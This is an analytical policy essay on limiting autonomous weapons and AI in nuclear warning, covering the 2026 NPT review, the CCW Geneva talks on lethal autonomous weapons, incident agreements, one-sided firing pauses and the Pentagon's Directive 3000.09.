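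*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea had all supported some version of the wording, while Russia objected that it was unnecessary. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. That is possible, but Russia is the only objector they name, and the conference president was cutting text on every subject, from 93 operative paragraphs to 45 between those two drafts. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) gives their view some support, reporting that the NPT's five nuclear-armed members worked together to remove specific commitments.

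The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, largely because of a dispute over Iran. The next one is in 2031. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting (Associated Press, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 95.5 WSB, 2026).

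| Commitment | Launch decision | Warning and advice |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French pledge, 2022 | Human control and involvement | Probably covered by "informing" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Human control | Not covered |
| US defence act, section 1638 | Human action to carry out the president's decision | AI permitted, with a warning to take care |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | No autonomous initiation | Human control and oversight of the systems, not binding |
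| NPT review, 2026 | Nothing agreed | Nothing agreed |

A president could fully keep the promise to Xi by making the decision personally, even if software as inconsistent as the language models in the crisis tests had raised the alarm, ranked the responses and drafted the advice. But the president would have a few minutes to decide and nothing to compare the advice with.

None of these commitments limits conventional strikes on radars, satellites or command posts that serve nuclear forces. The closest thing to a limit is a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which requires each side to notify the other immediately if it detects signs of interference with its warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. Notification could prevent a misunderstanding, but the agreement does not prohibit the interference, and China is not a party.

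### Separating warning from response

The largest gains in time would come from changing what leaders may do in response to an alarm. In 2008, four former senior American officials, George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn, called for longer warning and decision times for all nuclear ballistic missiles. A government could start by giving up launch on warning, so that leaders would not launch in response to any alarm, however convincing, until warheads had exploded. This policy would remove the deadline, whereas the software in the earlier example gained four minutes.

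Critics of waiting before retaliating reply that a country could lose its silo missiles and perhaps its leaders, and that an enemy who knew it would wait might be more willing to attack. The strength of this objection depends on how much of the country's arsenal would survive. A country with several submarines at sea and good communications could still retaliate massively, while one with a few land-based missiles has much more reason to fear waiting. Perry later proposed scrapping the American silo missiles, since they create most of the pressure to launch quickly.

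A promise to wait is easy to break, so some proposals add a physical delay. Crews could store warheads away from their missiles, or engineers could install parts that take hours to remove. A launch on a false alarm would then be impossible during that delay. The main objection is that in a crisis both sides might rush to restore their missiles, and each would see the other doing so. Inspectors would also struggle to check such measures on submarines. At the NPT conference, an early draft called for the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and agreements to exchange data, but Elbahtimy reports that the draft of 21 May asked nuclear-armed states only to "explore voluntary measures".

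Rivals can also share warning data. Over the New Year of 2000, Russian and American officers in Colorado watched together for false alarms that the date change might cause in computers. That year, the two governments agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but never did. Another country's sensors are about as independent as a second source can be. In a real emergency, though, the reassurance would come from officers of the country suspected of attacking, and leaders would have to decide whether to trust it.

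Before an alarm from an AI program put any forces on alert, a government could require confirmation from a sensor whose data the program had not processed. It could also use AI only to look for reasons an alarm might be false, such as an exercise running on the network or sunlight at a misleading angle. If such a program removed nine out of ten false alarms and dismissed one real attack in 100, detection would fall only from 99 to 98 percent, while the chance that an alarm in calm times was real would rise from 1 percent to about 9 percent. An enemy who learned how the program worked might try to disguise an attack as one of the errors it dismisses, so officers would still need to see the alarms it had rejected.

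## Can a treaty draw the line? The Geneva talks up to November 2026

Governments' promises about nuclear weapons don't cover conventional drones that might damage a warning radar. Diplomats have mostly sought rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention has separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons, and a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. Its 128 parties include all the major military powers. The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* treats their participation as almost as important as the substance of the rules. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

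### Prohibit some weapons and restrict the rest

The main proposal has two tiers, banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the others. The best-known version comes from the ICRC, which has promoted it since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot predict well enough. Armies could use other autonomous weapons if they limited the types of target and the duration, area and scale of each attack, and if people could supervise the weapon and switch it off. The proposal has no separate rule for swarms, so each clause has to be applied to them.

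The ban on unpredictable weapons would affect leaderless swarms most, because even their engineers struggle to predict what the group will do. But the ban concerns a weapon's effects, so a commander may not need to predict each drone's flight path. The commander may know that every drone will stay in a valley containing only tanks without knowing which tank each will hit. The same swarm might be lawful there but unlawful in a town. The ban would do less to regulate encounters between opposing swarms whose rules are secret. Because it protects civilians, a military lawyer could approve an attack that endangers none of them without asking how the enemy's software will respond.

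The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains the ban on targeting people. The ICRC can hardly imagine a realistic battle in which weapons used this way would not risk attacking civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups, argues on moral grounds that a person has to make the decision to end a life, because no machine can understand what that means.

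This clause would ban swarms that hunt infantry, including the mass-casualty swarms Kallenborn fears, but would allow swarms that destroy tanks with their crews inside. The Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut two years earlier in which ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. If that is accurate, people had less control over this attack than over the missions with Swarmer's software. The ban would have covered the attack only if the software was searching for people rather than equipment. Infantry do much of the fighting in Ukraine, so armies would probably give up more under this clause than under any other.

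For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. A bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target while they are aboard, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the drone arrives. The limit would rule out the raids on telephone networks and power plants that Bolen proposes. It would not protect a radar that warns of nuclear attack, which is also military by nature. Although this clause does the most for civilians, a treaty would need a separate rule for such radars because they are among the targets most likely to widen a war.

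Limits on duration and area matter because a commander's information goes out of date. Suppose a scout sees a column of trucks that can drive at 30 kilometres an hour. After ten minutes, the trucks could be anywhere within five kilometres, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After an hour, the area is 36 times as large, and a swarm still looking for them would pass many more civilian vehicles.

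A limit on scale would curb a flash war most directly. In the toy model of a border exchange, a stray salvo of two drones grew to about 310 launches in three minutes. If each side's machines could make only ten attacks before a person had to authorise more, the exchange would stop within about a minute, after no more than 20 launches. The cap would have to cover each side's whole force along that border, because if it applied to each swarm separately, an army with 20 swarms could still make 200 attacks.

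### From the December text to the September report

The experts' chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept a working text that changed from session to session. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, contains the wording the experts had provisionally agreed on. It follows the two-tier approach and includes limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks, though the wording is only that states "should" apply them. It has no ban on weapons that target people. It also includes a provision for states to ensure that they can deactivate a weapon in time or that the weapon can disable itself. A timer would satisfy this provision even when jamming has cut a swarm off from its operator.

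The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the definition, which covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" if the whole can find, choose and attack a target, and kill someone, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

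Since the combination can include several weapons, the definition can cover a swarm. The December text required a "functionally integrated" combination. The chair said the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts it. In a loose network, one machine may find a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and they may swap these roles during the fight. The new wording covers such a network more easily than the old, but lawyers may not be able to tell in advance which machines belong to the weapon. Sari thinks a state might have to legally review a sensor merely because its data could feed into an autonomous attack.

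The final report leaves out several provisions from earlier drafts. The table combines the December text with comments on the report by governments and the ICRC at a preparatory meeting the following week, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

| Subject | Text of 18 December 2025 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
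| Effects that nobody can anticipate and limit | Ban on use | Ban dropped |
| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Dropped |
| Significant changes to the mission made by the system itself | Only with human intervention | Dropped |
| Legal review after major modifications | States should carry it out | Dropped |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability | Words not used, but in the July 2026 draft | Dropped |
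| Human control and judgement | Needed | Still needed |
| Responsibility | Machines cannot bear it | Unchanged |

Brazil told the meeting that every earlier version had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability. The December text does not use those words, although its ban on unforeseeable effects partly addresses the same concerns. The July draft required all three properties, according to the ICRC.

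Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks in a newsletter and openly favours a treaty, reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that American and Russian representatives deleted or watered down widely supported provisions in September. He cites a person familiar with the talks who described the process to the Washington Post as "death by a thousand paper cuts". Neither he nor the states at the meeting identified which country was responsible for each deletion. Austria complained that "a few delegations" had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The American delegation said the group had needed more time to agree on some topics, including when to review modified systems.

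The cuts matter more for swarms than for most weapons. A missile that homes in on radars is fairly predictable even if no rule requires it to be, but a swarm may not be, and one update can change a hundred drones at once.

### Software whose targets a person approves

Many of the worst reported failures involve decision-support systems. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, concluded that an earlier working text would not cover such systems. The September definition seems to leave the same gap, because a person who accepts the system's proposal counts as intervening before the attack. If armies use Lavender and Maven as they say they do, both systems would fall outside the definition, even if the person spends only 20 seconds on each target.

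The gap is somewhat narrower than that suggests. According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, the chair stated for the record that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The group had rejected proposals to define the weapons by their purpose. If a program sends its proposals to armed drones, and changing a setting would let the drones attack without approval, the program and drones together are arguably already capable of autonomous attack, whereas a program that only prints a list for a pilot is not.

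The definition also has an exception for a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as one enemy formation. Ireland called the exception a loophole during the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The operator's original judgement becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Brazil wanted to tie the exception to the time and circumstances of the attack. The chair partly addressed the concern by recording that a category such as "tanks" does not count as a specific group if the system chooses targets within it.

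| System | Does the September definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| Swarm that searches a district for any tank | Yes |
| Missile that can attack only the column a commander picked | No |
| Swarm that can search for itself, sent against a column a commander picked | Open to argument |
| Software that proposes targets to a pilot | No |
| Software linked to drones that could attack without approval if a setting changed | Probably |

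These are readings of the definition and the chair's remarks, and governments may read both differently. The third row is uncertain because the main definition depends on what the swarm can do, while the exception seems to depend on how people use it.

### What governments want

Russia told the preparatory meeting that the existing laws of war fully cover autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new limits. It also said such weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. The United States, which prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, was more positive about the September report. It praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, and asked for more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

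China's position is less clear. In a 2022 paper for the expert group, it proposed banning only a narrow class of weapons. To be banned, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started, among other criteria, so almost any swarm with an off switch would fall outside the ban. At the preparatory meeting, China said briefly that it supported developing further rules and wanted a mandate acceptable to everyone.

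European governments disagreed mainly about how hard to push for a treaty. Austria wanted negotiations to start at once, arguing that separate national interpretations of the law could undermine it. Norway and Switzerland were open to combining binding rules with voluntary guidelines. France said it would accept a mandate to negotiate but was ready to work on a different mandate that could win consensus. Britain put more weight on preserving consensus, and Germany asked for work on a "meaningful instrument" without specifying a treaty.

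Most states in the majority argue that the law of war was not written with machines that choose targets in mind, and that ten years of discussion is enough. Bangladesh made a more pragmatic case, calling arms control a security calculation and warning that technology could overtake whatever the experts had agreed. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Jurist reported that by the middle of the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

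Some states take positions between the two camps. India opposes stigmatising new technology and says that states face different security conditions. Singapore also hopes for binding rules but argues that a treaty would have little effect if the states most capable of building these weapons did not join.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Two proposals for a treaty mandate emerged before the review conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in 2027, 15 more in 2028 and a draft by the end of that period.

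On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a resolution urging the CCW to start negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports 163 votes in favour, five against and nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against. The resolution calls for negotiations on "an instrument", which may or may not be legally binding, so the vote does not show that 163 states want a treaty. The campaign's count of 98 is a better guide to how many do.

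The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Schialer's proposal had clear majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, other governments had proposed alternatives to its main terms, including "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". On Friday, a "framework protocol" appeared, but few delegates seemed to know what the term meant. The Russian delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

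The majority kept making concessions through the night. The table shows how far the wording moved.

| Text | What the experts would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Seven states, October | Negotiate | Draft protocol in 2027 |
| Schialer, 23 October | Negotiate | Draft protocol by 2028 |
| About 2 am, 21 November | Negotiate by consensus | Instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, legal force open |
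| Adopted text, 21 November | Elaborate by consensus | Instrument, content and legal force open |

The talks ended just before 5 am on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. The expert group will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Løvold concluded that states serious about the problem would have to go elsewhere.

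The Swiss view has some merit. Under the previous mandate, the experts had to produce only elements of an instrument, and under the new one they have to produce the instrument itself. The change of verb probably matters less than the headlines suggested, because Russia could have blocked a treaty at the end of negotiations, as it blocked the word at the beginning. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more, because the experts could now fulfil their mandate with a list of good practices.

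### A treaty outside the CCW

After CCW talks failed to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, willing states negotiated treaties banning them elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. States could do the same for autonomous weapons, or the General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

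Not all supporters of a treaty would back moving the talks out of the CCW. South Africa wants the CCW to negotiate and cautioned against moving the talks to another forum, and South Korea warned that competing efforts could weaken the rules. The vote of 163 to five was for negotiations within the CCW, so it is poor evidence of support for leaving it.

A treaty without the major powers could reduce some dangers more than others. It could protect civilians wherever its members fight, and it could make the weapons harder to buy if members agreed not to make or sell them. It might also affect allies that stayed out, since a German or Norwegian unit could not take part in a joint swarm attack that its own law forbade. But it would do little about a flash war between the United States and China, because neither side's machines would be subject to it. Members can also leave because they fear a neighbour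 that has not joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

### Definitions, updates and inspections

One practical objection, even to a treaty that every major power joined, is that nobody can define a swarm well enough to regulate it. Roboticists disagree about whether a centrally controlled group counts, and a manufacturer could get around any minimum number of drones by selling them in smaller groups. The September definition avoids this problem by not using the word "swarm". It applies to any combination of weapons with the stated capability, whether three drones or 300.

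The same difficulty arises when a rule depends on quantity. If a rule allows each weapon ten attacks, a group of 100 drones may make 1,000 attacks if each drone counts as a weapon, but only ten if the group counts as one. Negotiators could settle this by applying limits to each operation that a commander orders, which is roughly the approach in the December text, with its phrase "scale of the operation". Ireland argued in September that it is futile to look for a watertight definition before negotiations start. That seems right, because the best place to draw the line depends on what the rules will forbid.

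A second objection is that an update can remove any limit written in software. Within a day, an update could enable a swarm that recognises only tanks to recognise people. The capability test helps when the forbidden mode is already installed, because the definition applies even if the army leaves that mode switched off. It helps less when the mode does not exist yet. The obvious remedy is to review weapons after major changes, which is one of the provisions that dropped out in September.

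Some physical limits are harder to remove than software limits. A drone whose battery lasts 20 minutes cannot search for two hours, and a software update cannot make a small warhead destroy a building. Negotiators could rely on such limits to restrict duration, range and destructive power, but they have no physical limit that would enforce a ban on targeting people, because the same camera can find a tank or a soldier.

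The third objection, that nobody can inspect compliance, is the most serious. Inspectors can count missiles or test a factory for chemicals, but two drones that look identical may run different software, and the owner can change it after the inspectors leave. Governments also guard the evidence inspectors would need. Before the September report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should require states to share source code or training data.

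Supporters can reply that much of the law of war works without inspectors. The CCW's own ban on blinding lasers has no inspection system. Such rules affect what armies buy, what their lawyers approve and what courts can punish. Wreckage can also provide evidence, as Ukrainian investigators say it did with the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. But most armies could do without blinding lasers. A government that expects to lose a war without autonomous swarms has a much stronger reason to cheat, and to suspect its enemy of cheating.

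Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check compliance in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). For each attack, the army would record who authorised it, what information that person had and what they ordered. The army would keep the record secret but compute a short digital fingerprint from it and give the fingerprint to an international body. If someone later questioned the attack, inspectors could request the record and recompute the fingerprint. Changing even one character of the record would change the fingerprint, so the army could not rewrite the record without being caught.

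Such records could show more than that a person pressed a button. If they included the times when the proposal appeared and when the officer accepted it, they would reveal a 20-second review. For a swarm, they could show whether the officer chose particular vehicles or only drew a zone. Inspectors could also check a random sample, which would detect a common practice much better than an occasional violation. If 100 of 1,000 attacks lacked human authorisation, a sample of 50 would miss all of them only about once in 200 tries. If only ten did, it would miss them all about 60 percent of the time.

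The fingerprint proves only that a record has not changed. An army could invent an approval before lodging it, or keep no record of an attack and deny it happened. Inventing approvals for thousands of attacks would require many people to keep quiet, and each false record would have to agree with radar tracks, wreckage and other evidence outside the army's control. Inspectors would probably see the records only after the fighting, too late to stop an exchange between swarms. But they would not need to see the source code or training data that Turkey refuses to share.

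## Limits short of a treaty: incident agreements, built-in pauses and national rules

The Geneva experts have until 2028 to draft an instrument, which may not be binding. In the meantime, rival governments could agree on rules for encounters between their drones, armies could build limits into their own weapons, and companies could refuse to supply software for some uses. Most of these steps need fewer signatures than a treaty, but governments can drop them more easily.

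### Rules for chance encounters

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other at close range and sometimes collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks such as aiming guns at the other side's ships, and set up regular meetings to review incidents. It did not limit how many ships either side could have.

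CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Horowitz and Scharre, proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement" along the same lines, mainly for uncrewed aircraft and vessels. It would be a confidence-building measure, a step rivals take to avoid a war neither wants, such as sharing information or announcing an exercise. The agreement would mainly aim to stop one side from mistaking an accident for something the other side ordered. The paper also draws on prize law, the old rules on which ships a captain could attack or seize in wartime, because those captains spent long periods out of reach of their governments.

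Suppose an armed, uncrewed American patrol boat loses its radio link near a disputed reef and drifts towards a Chinese warship. Without an incident agreement, the Chinese captain sees only an armed boat that keeps coming and doesn't answer. If the two countries had an agreement, the Americans would have announced the patrol beforehand, and the boat would broadcast a signal that nobody was controlling it, much as ships that cannot manoeuvre already show two red lights. The captain would move away and ask about the boat over a hotline.

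The hotline helps only if the call is finished before the boat arrives. During a five-minute call, a boat moving at 15 metres a second covers 4.5 kilometres, and a drone at 50 metres a second covers 15 kilometres. Areas closed to autonomous vehicles could provide that distance. Horowitz and Scharre suggest closing demilitarised zones, airliner routes and places where territorial claims overlap. But a government may refuse to keep its drones out of waters it claims, because staying away could look like giving up the claim. Governments might more easily accept a closed area around radars that warn of nuclear attack, since those radars are mostly on undisputed land.

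Horowitz and Scharre also propose marking vehicles with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. They acknowledge that markings help only if armies have good reasons to be truthful. An army could label a remotely controlled boat as one that returns fire automatically to keep others away. Even honest labels can mislead, because operators have sometimes misunderstood the autonomous functions of their own systems.

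CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart, deals with this problem by separating what a rival can check from what it cannot.

| A rival can often check | A rival cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Whether software or a person is steering |
| Visible weapons | Whether a nuclear weapon is aboard |
| Lights, markings and radio broadcasts | Which rules for opening fire the software follows |
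| Behaviour in everyday encounters | How many vehicles are in the area |

Shugart would base an agreement on the first column. That seems the better approach, because a radar operator can see whether a drone boat stays 500 metres away without knowing anything about its software. But such an agreement would leave out what the captain most needs to know, which is how the boat will respond to a warning shot.

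### Who would have to agree

The United States and China could start by amending the agreements they signed on maritime consultation in 1998 and on safe encounters in 2014. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, wrote in 2020 in favour of confidence-building measures on military AI, citing the 1972 agreement. But Chinese officials tend to want mutual trust before verification, while Western governments usually see verification as a way to build trust. China also prefers checks that involve many countries. Shugart therefore suggests developing the rules in a regional naval forum first.

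Few people have worked on the details. Founders Pledge granted CNAS $100,000 to study whether an incidents agreement is feasible. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, from Founders Pledge, describes a workshop that followed, where one participant thought that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* relays a warning that states still have no established protocols for an accident with an autonomous system.

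The record of similar agreements is mixed. Collisions between American and Soviet ships became rarer and less severe after the 1972 agreement, but Soviet warships were still deliberately bumping American ones in the 1980s. Horowitz, writing in 2026, credits the agreement with only mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. Chinese warships have come dangerously close to American ones despite the agreements of 1998 and 2014. India and China had agreed to limit weapons along their border, and when their troops clashed in 2020, they fought with fists and clubs. Soldiers still died, though probably fewer than in a firefight.

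Hotlines have a similar weakness: according to Shugart, China treats military contact as a reward for better American behaviour, so the line is most likely to go unanswered when relations are worst. His proposed agreement would also let either side suspend most of the rules at any time. He accepts that governments might do so in a serious crisis, partly because shooting down a drone lets them show resolve without killing anyone. A formal suspension would at least warn the other side, but it would lift most of the rules when an accident would be most dangerous.

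Breaking an agreed rule can also make matters worse, because a captain who expects a drone to keep its distance may take a close approach more seriously than one who has no such expectation. An incidents agreement also does not limit the spread of autonomous weapons to new owners. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, lists proliferation alongside miscalculation and escalation among the risks that confidence-building measures should address.

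### Promising to shoot second

A government can adopt some rules without another country's agreement. For example, it could announce that its autonomous vehicles will fire only if someone fires at them. Horowitz and Scharre think that if every country did this, the result could be stable, because no country would have a reason to fire first unless it wanted a war.

*A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation* (2019), a plan by experts with differing views on autonomous weapons, includes a similar safeguard. Autonomous weapons would not start hostilities unless a person had explicitly authorised it, and armies would make patrols and exercises easy to tell apart from attacks.

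A rule against firing first addresses the failure in Scharre's example of the radar-hunting drone, which goes wrong at the first shot. It does not protect against software that mistakes sunlight for a rocket flame and fires back at an attack that never happened. It also does not stop an exchange from growing if each reply is larger than the attack before it.

Under the 2019 plan, armies would also refrain from jamming the link a rival needs to recall its own weapons. This would have helped the drifting patrol boat. Armies would give up little by following this rule in peacetime, but it would be hard to follow in a war because the link that carries an order to turn back can also carry an order to attack.

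Rivals could more easily promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, ships or submarines. In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed a nuclear-armed one, so no state would have had to give anything up. Shugart would not let the right to suspend the rules apply to this promise. Horowitz and Scharre's version would not cover missiles and torpedoes, because they are one-way weapons. It would therefore probably not cover Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that Horowitz considers more a torpedo than a platform.

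### Limits inside the weapons

An army can limit its own weapons without anyone's consent. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) divides the options into limits on the weapon, limits on where armies use it, and ways for people to supervise it.

Human supervision matters most between a warning and the response, because without it a single false alarm can set off an attack. A person would have to authorise take-off as well as firing, because a rival could mistake the take-off for an attack. Bolen's swarms, which could take off as soon as sensors detect an enemy strike, would break this rule. An army that adopts the rule risks losing some drones on the ground while they wait for authorisation.

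Approval can also become outdated. Suppose a commander approves a strike on a truck, the drone loses sight of it behind a building, and two minutes later the software starts tracking a similar truck. An article from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests tying each approval to the evidence that justified it. If the sensor data, the software version or the target's track changed, the approval would lapse and the drone would need a new one. NSCAI, a commission on AI that advised the US government until 2021, similarly favoured more frequent human authorisation for long missions in changing surroundings.

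If ten drones each need renewed approval every ten minutes, their commander receives 60 requests an hour, as many as in the border incident that ended with 15-second vetoes. Frequent approval therefore works for a small group or a slow mission. For a large swarm, it would probably recreate the hurried reviews it was meant to prevent, unless the army also used fewer drones at a time.

Fixed limits on number, area and duration require less attention. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had similar limits. It caused damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and it had an expiry date. The worm spread beyond its intended site and infected computers in 150 countries, but CNAS credits these safeguards with preventing collateral damage. A swarm that strays over a border would need the same kind of limits, because nobody may be able to reach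 it.

An army can enforce a limit on the number of attacks a drone swarm makes even without a working radio link. To limit a swarm of 100 drones to ten attacks, a commander could give ten of them permission before launch to attack once each, and use the other 90 to search or relay messages. This is safer than having the drones keep a shared count, because groups that lost contact with each other would count separately and could together exceed ten. The commander would lose a permitted attack whenever one of the ten crashed before attacking, so officers who expect heavy losses would be tempted to give 30 drones permission instead.

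### When the link fails

A drone that has lost contact can stand down by landing, circling or returning. This prevents an attack that nobody can stop, but it also rewards jamming. An army that expects jamming throughout a war will probably reserve automatic stand-down for peacetime patrols and for weapons that search for their own targets.

Engineers also have to decide when a drone may resume its mission. The Modern War Institute article recommends that a serious failure remove permission at once, and that the system regain it only after a sustained period of good data. If one clear image could cancel out 30 seconds of corrupted ones, a drone could switch between standing down and attacking each time its picture flickered. But if recovery is slow, an enemy may be able to keep the swarm out of action by interfering occasionally. The article therefore recommends that testers attack the recovery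 rules as well as the software that recognises targets.

None of these limits shows how two opposing forces will react to each other. Joint tests could, but rivals would have to start with something less secret than their combat software, such as the rules their patrol boats follow to avoid collisions. According to Horowitz and Scharre, even sharing test methods has a drawback, because a rival with better tests will have fewer accidents but also weapons that work better in a war.

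### What a one-sided pause costs

Unlike the trading halt during the flash crash, which stopped everyone at once, an army can pause only its own fire, and the other side may take advantage of the pause.

Suppose two forces with 100 drones each are exchanging fire, and each destroys five of the other's drones every ten seconds. If one side pauses for a minute and the other doesn't, the first loses 30 drones without replying. That may still be a good bargain if the exchange began by accident. Assume that a pause always ends an accidental exchange, which would otherwise cost each side all 100 drones. If *q* is the chance that it was an accident and *L* is the number of drones lost by pausing during a real attack, the pause is worth it when

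100*q* > (1 − *q*)*L*

| Pause | Drones lost by pausing if the attack is real | Worth it if the chance of an accident is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Up to 5 | 5% |
| 1 minute | 30 | 23% |
| 1 minute, while interceptors stop two-thirds of the attacks | 10 | 9% |
| 3 minutes | 90 | 47% |

In calm times, almost every stray shot is an accident, so even a three-minute pause is worth the risk. In the middle of a war, hardly any stray shots are accidents, and a one-minute pause is too long. The choice is hardest in a crisis, when officers suspect the worst and may greatly underestimate the chance of an accident. The table also covers only drones. If the exchange could grow into a war that kills people, a pause is worth the risk even when an accident is much less likely.

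A five-second pause was enough for the stock exchange, where other programs could start buying again. It is too short for an officer to understand an attack, although it might allow one more radar sweep. The option in the third row looks more promising. The army stops its counterattacks for a minute but keeps shooting down incoming weapons, so the losses from pausing are a third as large. This option requires interceptors that an opponent can distinguish from attack drones, which is difficult if the same drones do both jobs.

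Another way to limit the loss is to pause for ten seconds and extend the pause only while the other side has also stopped launching. An opponent who keeps firing can then launch only one salvo of five drones without a response. The software needs to track launches rather than arrivals, because drones that left a base 15 kilometres away before the pause would keep arriving for five minutes and would be mistaken for a sign that the other side had ignored the pause.

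Agreeing on a pause in advance would help both sides, because each would understand why the other had stopped firing. But each would also know exactly how long the other would hold its fire, which a government planning a surprise attack could exploit. This is the main reason to keep the one-sided part of the pause short and extend the pause only with evidence that the opponent has stopped too.

### The Pentagon's directive

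National rules can make such limits compulsory for one country's forces. The best-known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, describes the version that took effect on 25 January 2023 as the first major update since the 2012 original. The directive requires autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to work in realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The weapons must complete an attack within the time and area their commander intended, or else break it off or seek an operator's input. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before use, but supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks are exempt from that review.

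The rule on time and area would help in an incident by requiring a swarm that had drifted outside its zone to stop or seek operator input. The directive does much less to limit coupling. It covers weapons, so it does not apply to a program that turns a warning into a list of targets for a person to approve. It also does not specifically require tests against another country's automated forces, though realistic tests could include simulated ones.

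Deveraux (2026) sees a different gap in the directive, which sets out how to develop autonomous weapons but gives soldiers too little guidance on using them. Deveraux also argues that people always control such weapons, because they design them, assign their missions and decide when and where to use them. That standard is too easy to meet, because an officer who sends out a swarm at dawn would still count as controlling it at noon, even if conditions on the ground had changed. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) would hold the Pentagon to a stricter standard, meaningful human control.

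The directive allows autonomous weapons, subject to conditions and a review process, both of which the Pentagon can change without asking Congress. People have often misread it. An official from the office that rewrote it recalls in War on the Rocks that campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon had killer robots in the basement, while many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were forbidden.

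It is now doing so. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days. Summarizing a Washington Post report for Xinhua in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, 谭 (2026) writes that the government had not published a new version by late September, around the deadline. 谭 also notes that the 2023 text contains provisions similar to those American diplomats helped to delete in Geneva that month. The update may still keep them, since a government can accept a rule for itself and oppose it as an international obligation.

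### Rules based on how software behaves

In a 2025 article calling for regulation grounded in the technology, Rajan and Badman say they think labels such as "fully autonomous" leave out many dangerous systems. They propose extra oversight for systems that meet two conditions. First, the system depends on machine learning in a way that creates particular risks, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain or changing after deployment. Second, machine learning contributes to decisions or advice on using lethal force, with or without human supervision.

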